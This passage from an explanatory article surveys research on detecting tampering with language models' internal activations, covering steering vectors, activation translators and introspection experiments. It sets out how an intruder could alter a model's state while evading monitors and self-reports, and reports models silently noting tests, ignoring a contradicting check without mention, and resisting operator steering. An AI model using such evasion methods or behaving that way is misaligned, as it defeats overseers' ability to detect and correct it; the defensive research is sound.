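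Steering can also bias an answer that looks like a self-report. Ferrara kept the emotion directions active while the models answered, and compared the models' reports about themselves with their judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. At higher steering strengths, the models named pain about as often for the passage as for themselves. For sadness and fear, they named the emotion more often for themselves in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points. Without the passage as a control, every mention of an emotion would have looked like successful detection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, adding a vector led a model to claim that it had intended to write a word he had inserted into its turn.

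The operator can't avoid these problems by asking a clean copy of the model. If a trusted server reprocesses the conversation, the altered activations are gone, and the copy can judge only the text. The operator therefore has to ask the suspect server, where an intruder who can write to memory could also change the scores for "Yes" and "No" directly. Even if the intruder leaves the scores alone, the model computes each new activation from the altered ones, which can bias its answer much as a faulty sensor biases a state observer's estimate.

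A model's denial is very weak evidence that its state is unaltered. Suppose one conversation in 100 is altered, and the model reports 20% of alterations with no false alarms. If it answers "No", the probability that its state has been altered falls only from 1% to 0.8%. A "Yes" would be much more informative if the false-alarm rate were that low, and the operator could respond by saving the cache and replaying the conversation.

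## Can the content of the state be compared with what the model was given?

A replay can show that a state is wrong, but not what the change is about. A program that translates activations into words might reveal this. For example, if someone added a vector for "bread" while a model summarised a rental contract, the translation might mention bread even though nothing in the text relates to it.

### Translating activations into text

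*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a translator built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one residual-stream vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original vector from those paragraphs alone.

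If h is the activation, z the verbaliser's text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

If z leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor can't recover it and the error stays high. The verbaliser can therefore learn without anyone labelling what the activations mean. Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because the verbaliser produced nonsense without this step.

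The researchers score a translator by the fraction of variance it explains. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their translators for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is √0.3, or about 55%, of an activation's typical distance from the average, so a small alteration could easily go unmentioned. Each translator also reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

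Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code the two copies might have developed.

Another test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The translation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model went on to use. The researchers rewrote the translation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the translation had picked up something that affected the output. Anyone with a reconstructor and write access to the activations can therefore compose a steering vector in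 plain English.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) defines an Activation Oracle as a single fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation, so an operator could ask it directly about bread. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists words that the model is ready to output but may never write. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that filters out some of the spurious words.

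### Checking the translation against the prompt

An operator could use a translator to detect tampering by translating the activations at several tokens, extracting the claims from each translation, and having another program check whether the recorded text supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did nearly the same thing, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, to measure how often the translations are wrong. Nobody had altered the states, so in a tampering check every unsupported claim could have been a false alarm. Many claims were unsupported, and their share hardly changed during training.

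Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, a translation named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be used to test individual claims.

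A tamper monitor should therefore ignore details and look for a recurring theme unrelated to the text, such as bread when the text is a rental contract. A change that fits the subject is much harder to spot. In the BlockJack example, the altered reply attributed a patient's chest pain to food and stress. If a translation of that state mentioned indigestion, a judge could mistake it for a normal thought about chest pain.

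False alarms also become more likely as a reply gets longer. Suppose a translation of an unaltered activation has a 2% chance of containing an unrelated theme. If the monitor checks 50 tokens, the chance of at least one such theme is 64%. If the monitor raises an alarm only after finding three, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 8%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring tokens.

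Translation is expensive too. The verbaliser is as large as the model, and if it writes 150 tokens about each of 50 activations, it generates 7,500 tokens. This costs over six times as much as replaying an average request, if a generated token costs five times as much as a prompt token, as estimated earlier. An operator would probably translate only the states that a cheaper monitor had flagged.

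One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests did alter the state. They wanted to know whether translations could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each conversation and counted the conversation as positive if any translation referred to a test. When they steered the model's awareness of being tested, this measure changed in the direction they had predicted, even in conversations where the written text rarely mentioned a test.

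A translator can therefore detect the effect of steering. But the same measure was higher for real tests than for ordinary use, so a translation that mentions a test doesn't show whether the idea came from a steering vector or from the conversation.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says these tools are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and aren't designed to detect tampering.

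Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the translators to combine several layers and tokens, which reduced the number of false claims. Their tests included identifying whether a hint had misled a model and whether the model had silently made up information. Longer training made the translators worse at some of these tasks, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful translation.

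### Unmentioned concepts in unaltered states

Even a perfect translator would find concepts that the text doesn't contain, because models normally produce such concepts as they work. In the couplet example, the model's state contained a rabbit at the end of the first line because the next line had to rhyme, although the text hadn't mentioned one. A model may also infer a user's occupation from a question, and the translations often include such inferences.

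In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated that the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, then ran a program to check. The researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model still reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the translations suggested that it had relied on its earlier result. A monitor that compared the state only with the program's output would have found a number that the output didn't explain.

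The case hardest to distinguish from tampering came from early versions of the same model, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the translations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the translations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned others.

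Faulty training data caused the translations. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A steering vector for Russian could have produced much the same translations, but here the state was exactly what the weights computed from the text, so a replay would have found no difference.

This problem may grow as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As a model does more of its reasoning silently, its unaltered state will contain more concepts that don't appear in the text.

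An operator could allow for legitimate inferences by also translating the replayed state and comparing the two translations. But the replay already shows whether the state is altered. The translations would then help the operator find out what the alteration does, such as whether it concerns bread or refusals.

### Inserted words and planted intentions

A model could also do the comparison itself, since its later layers have access to both the text and the earlier state. To test this, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted "bread" as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called the word an accident.

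In a second version, Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted word. The model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. A vector for an unrelated word didn't have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on whether the word matched its earlier state. The effect peaked at an earlier layer than in the injected-thoughts test, which suggests the two kinds of report use different mechanisms.

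This gives the wrong result as a tamper test in both versions. In the first, the model flagged a problem even though its state followed from the recorded text, which included the inserted word. In the second, the model flagged nothing even though someone had altered its state. An intruder who plants a concept and a matching word together removes the mismatch that the model relies on.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, located part of this comparison in the KV cache. They used pairs of prompts, one open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific (the same request about haggis). Llama-3.1-70B answered and then had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Before or during this report, the researchers replaced the user prompt's cached keys and values with those from the other prompt in the pair, leaving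 all the visible text unchanged.

When the model had freely answered the open prompt, it correctly reported that nobody had inserted anything. If the researchers then swapped in the cache of the haggis prompt, the model could wrongly report an insertion. They produced this error in all eight subjects they tried, though the best moment for the swap varied.

The reverse swap made the model miss real insertions. For five subjects, the researchers began the answer to the open prompt with words such as "Haggis is", and the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had inserted text. After they swapped in the cache of the matching specific prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model therefore detects insertions by comparing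 the topic stored at the user's tokens with the topic of the answer, and it makes this comparison only when it has to report.

The swaps also show a limit to what such a report can reveal. In the first experiment, the cache was altered and the text was the model's own, but the model reported that text had been inserted. It had detected a mismatch between the two but wrongly attributed it to the text.

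Models also respond to inserted text without being prompted to. If a model gives a token probability p, the token's surprise is S = −ln p. The entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's distribution. If "Paris" has probability 0.9 and "Lyon" has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Drawing "Paris" gives a surprise of 0.11 and drawing "Lyon" gives 2.30, so S − H is −0.22 nine times out of ten and 1.98 otherwise, which averages zero. Text from another source usually has higher surprise, so its average S − H is above zero.

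Asvin G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens raise the entropy of the model's next prediction. Steering along directions that represent surprise also changed the entropy. Each of five large models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading those of the other four. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

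This second cue doesn't explain the models' explicit reports. When the researchers applied only the part of the cache swap along the entropy and surprise directions, the report didn't change, but applying only the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. Surprise wouldn't reveal a steering vector either. As with the innovation in Kalman World Models, S − H still averages zero because the server draws tokens from the altered probabilities.

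In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) separated two further cues, style and preference. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

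An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model recognised the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual choice. Between 32% and 40% of the time, Opus 4.5 either recognised the text as foreign or went back to its usual choice, but not both. For example, it returned to indie games while maintaining that it had written the argument for blockbusters.

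Some of the apparent recognition had more trivial causes. In transcripts of longer tasks, the test software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. An intruder who alters the cache leaves no formatting tags and may not change the style, so these detection rates don't apply to altered states.

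### Seen or injected?

In models that read images, an injected concept can be confused with the image as well as with the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* tested six such models. Each model saw an image and was told in the prompt that an experimenter might have injected a separate "thought". It then had to name the main object in the image, report whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

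To count as correct, a model had to report the injection, name the concept, and not list the concept as something it saw. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B was correct for 35% of 150 concepts. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 runs without an injection. When the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same vectors made the model name the concept 3% of the time, so steering alone doesn't explain the 35%. None of the other models clearly did better than steering alone.

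When the image showed an unrelated object, the figure fell from 35% to 3%. The model usually still named the object correctly, but it reported an injection in only 15% of runs, compared with 45% for the blank image. Real photographs had a similar effect. This matters for deployed models because they normally process plenty of real input.

The researchers traced the interference by replacing the image's activations with those of the blank image from a chosen layer onward. Starting at layer 15 restored the rate to 33%, but starting at layer 25 barely helped. The model's text positions must therefore pick up the image's interfering information between those two layers.

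A stronger injection was more likely to pass for something real. The strength here is the length of the added vector relative to the activation:

| Strength | Runs in which the model listed the injected concept as visible in the blank image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 51% |

Correct reports also depended on the prompt's wording and the order of its questions. Without the sentence stating that an injected thought is separate from the image, correct reports fell from 35% to 10%, and the model listed the concept as visible 65% of the time. Asking about the injection before the image reduced correct reports to zero. Adding a direction associated with "yes" answers then raised them to 39%, so the information was still present. With the standard prompt, the same direction mostly caused false alarms, in up to 83% of unaltered runs.

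The location of the injection made the largest difference. When the researchers added a visual concept to the activations at the image tokens, Gemma listed the object as visible in almost half the runs and reported an injection in at most 2%. Random vectors at those tokens led it to report an injection in up to 46% of runs. An alteration that makes sense as part of the image is therefore more likely to go unreported than a meaningless one.

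The same alteration changed ordinary descriptions. The researchers added a visual concept to the activations for 108 photographs that didn't contain it and asked for a caption. The injected object appeared in 87% of the captions, but in none when nothing was injected. Asking directly whether the object was in the picture was a poor check, because the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated vectors had a similar effect.

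False positives also occurred. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, although nobody had injected anything. The "thoughts" were unmentioned concepts that came from normal associations with the pictures, such as "loyalty" for a dog or "temptation" for an apple.

### Altered state or unusual input?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this confusion affects text models too. The usual concept-injection test has only altered and unaltered runs, so the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which of them the model is responding to.

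They added a third kind of run, in which a prompt tells the model it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it. This makes the state unusual, but it is still what the weights compute from the text. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done well when they only had to distinguish injections from ordinary runs, but both often reported an injected thought when the concept had come from the prompt.

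The researchers then gave the models three answers to choose from: a manipulated prompt, altered activations, or neither. Llama scored close to chance and chose "altered activations" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

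A model could correctly represent what is in its state without knowing how it got there, so failing to name the source doesn't show that these models can't monitor their states at all. Singh and colleagues accept much of this argument, and they think training could probably teach models to separate the two cases. Asvin G. and Lindsey's cache swaps add some evidence that not every report is a reaction to irregularity in general, because the reports in that experiment depended on whether two particular topics matched.

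For an operator, the source of an unusual internal state matters more than whether the model is truly introspecting. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule, reporting an alteration whenever an activation exceeds a certain size, might detect injections reliably without any self-monitoring. An operator would be happy with that if it worked, but a detector that reacts to anything irregular will also react to legitimate prompts. Many companies give their assistants standing instructions to play a character or keep returning to a product, which is similar to telling a model that it is obsessed with something.

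The operator has an advantage over the model in this experiment, because a separate program can search the prompt for the reported concept. If the model reports a thought about the sea and its instructions mention the sea, the report needs no further explanation. This search would handle the obsession prompts but not "loyalty" for a dog, because the word "loyalty" appears nowhere in the input.

### Returning to the task while steered

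Some models correct the effects of steering without being asked about their state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B began to drift off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models did this less often.

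The restart could be a reaction to the altered activations or to the irrelevant words the model had just written. McKenzie and colleagues think the words often trigger it. A model doesn't need access to its own activations to notice a paragraph about bread in its explanation of a rental contract. An unaltered model or a person could notice it by reading the reply.

The recovery after the restart is harder to explain this way. Once a model has written a few relevant sentences, further relevant sentences become more likely, which could keep it on topic despite the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't fully account for the recovery. They also identified 26 internal features associated with staying on topic or leaving it. When they set these features to zero, using random features as a control, the model made fresh attempts 25% less often. Part of the recovery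 therefore seems to depend on particular processes inside the model, though these needn't represent that someone has altered its state.

The model also can't distinguish a malicious vector from one that its operator added for safety, so it may resist both. And a restart requires a visible mistake, so a steering vector that produces a fluent, relevant but wrong answer won't trigger one.
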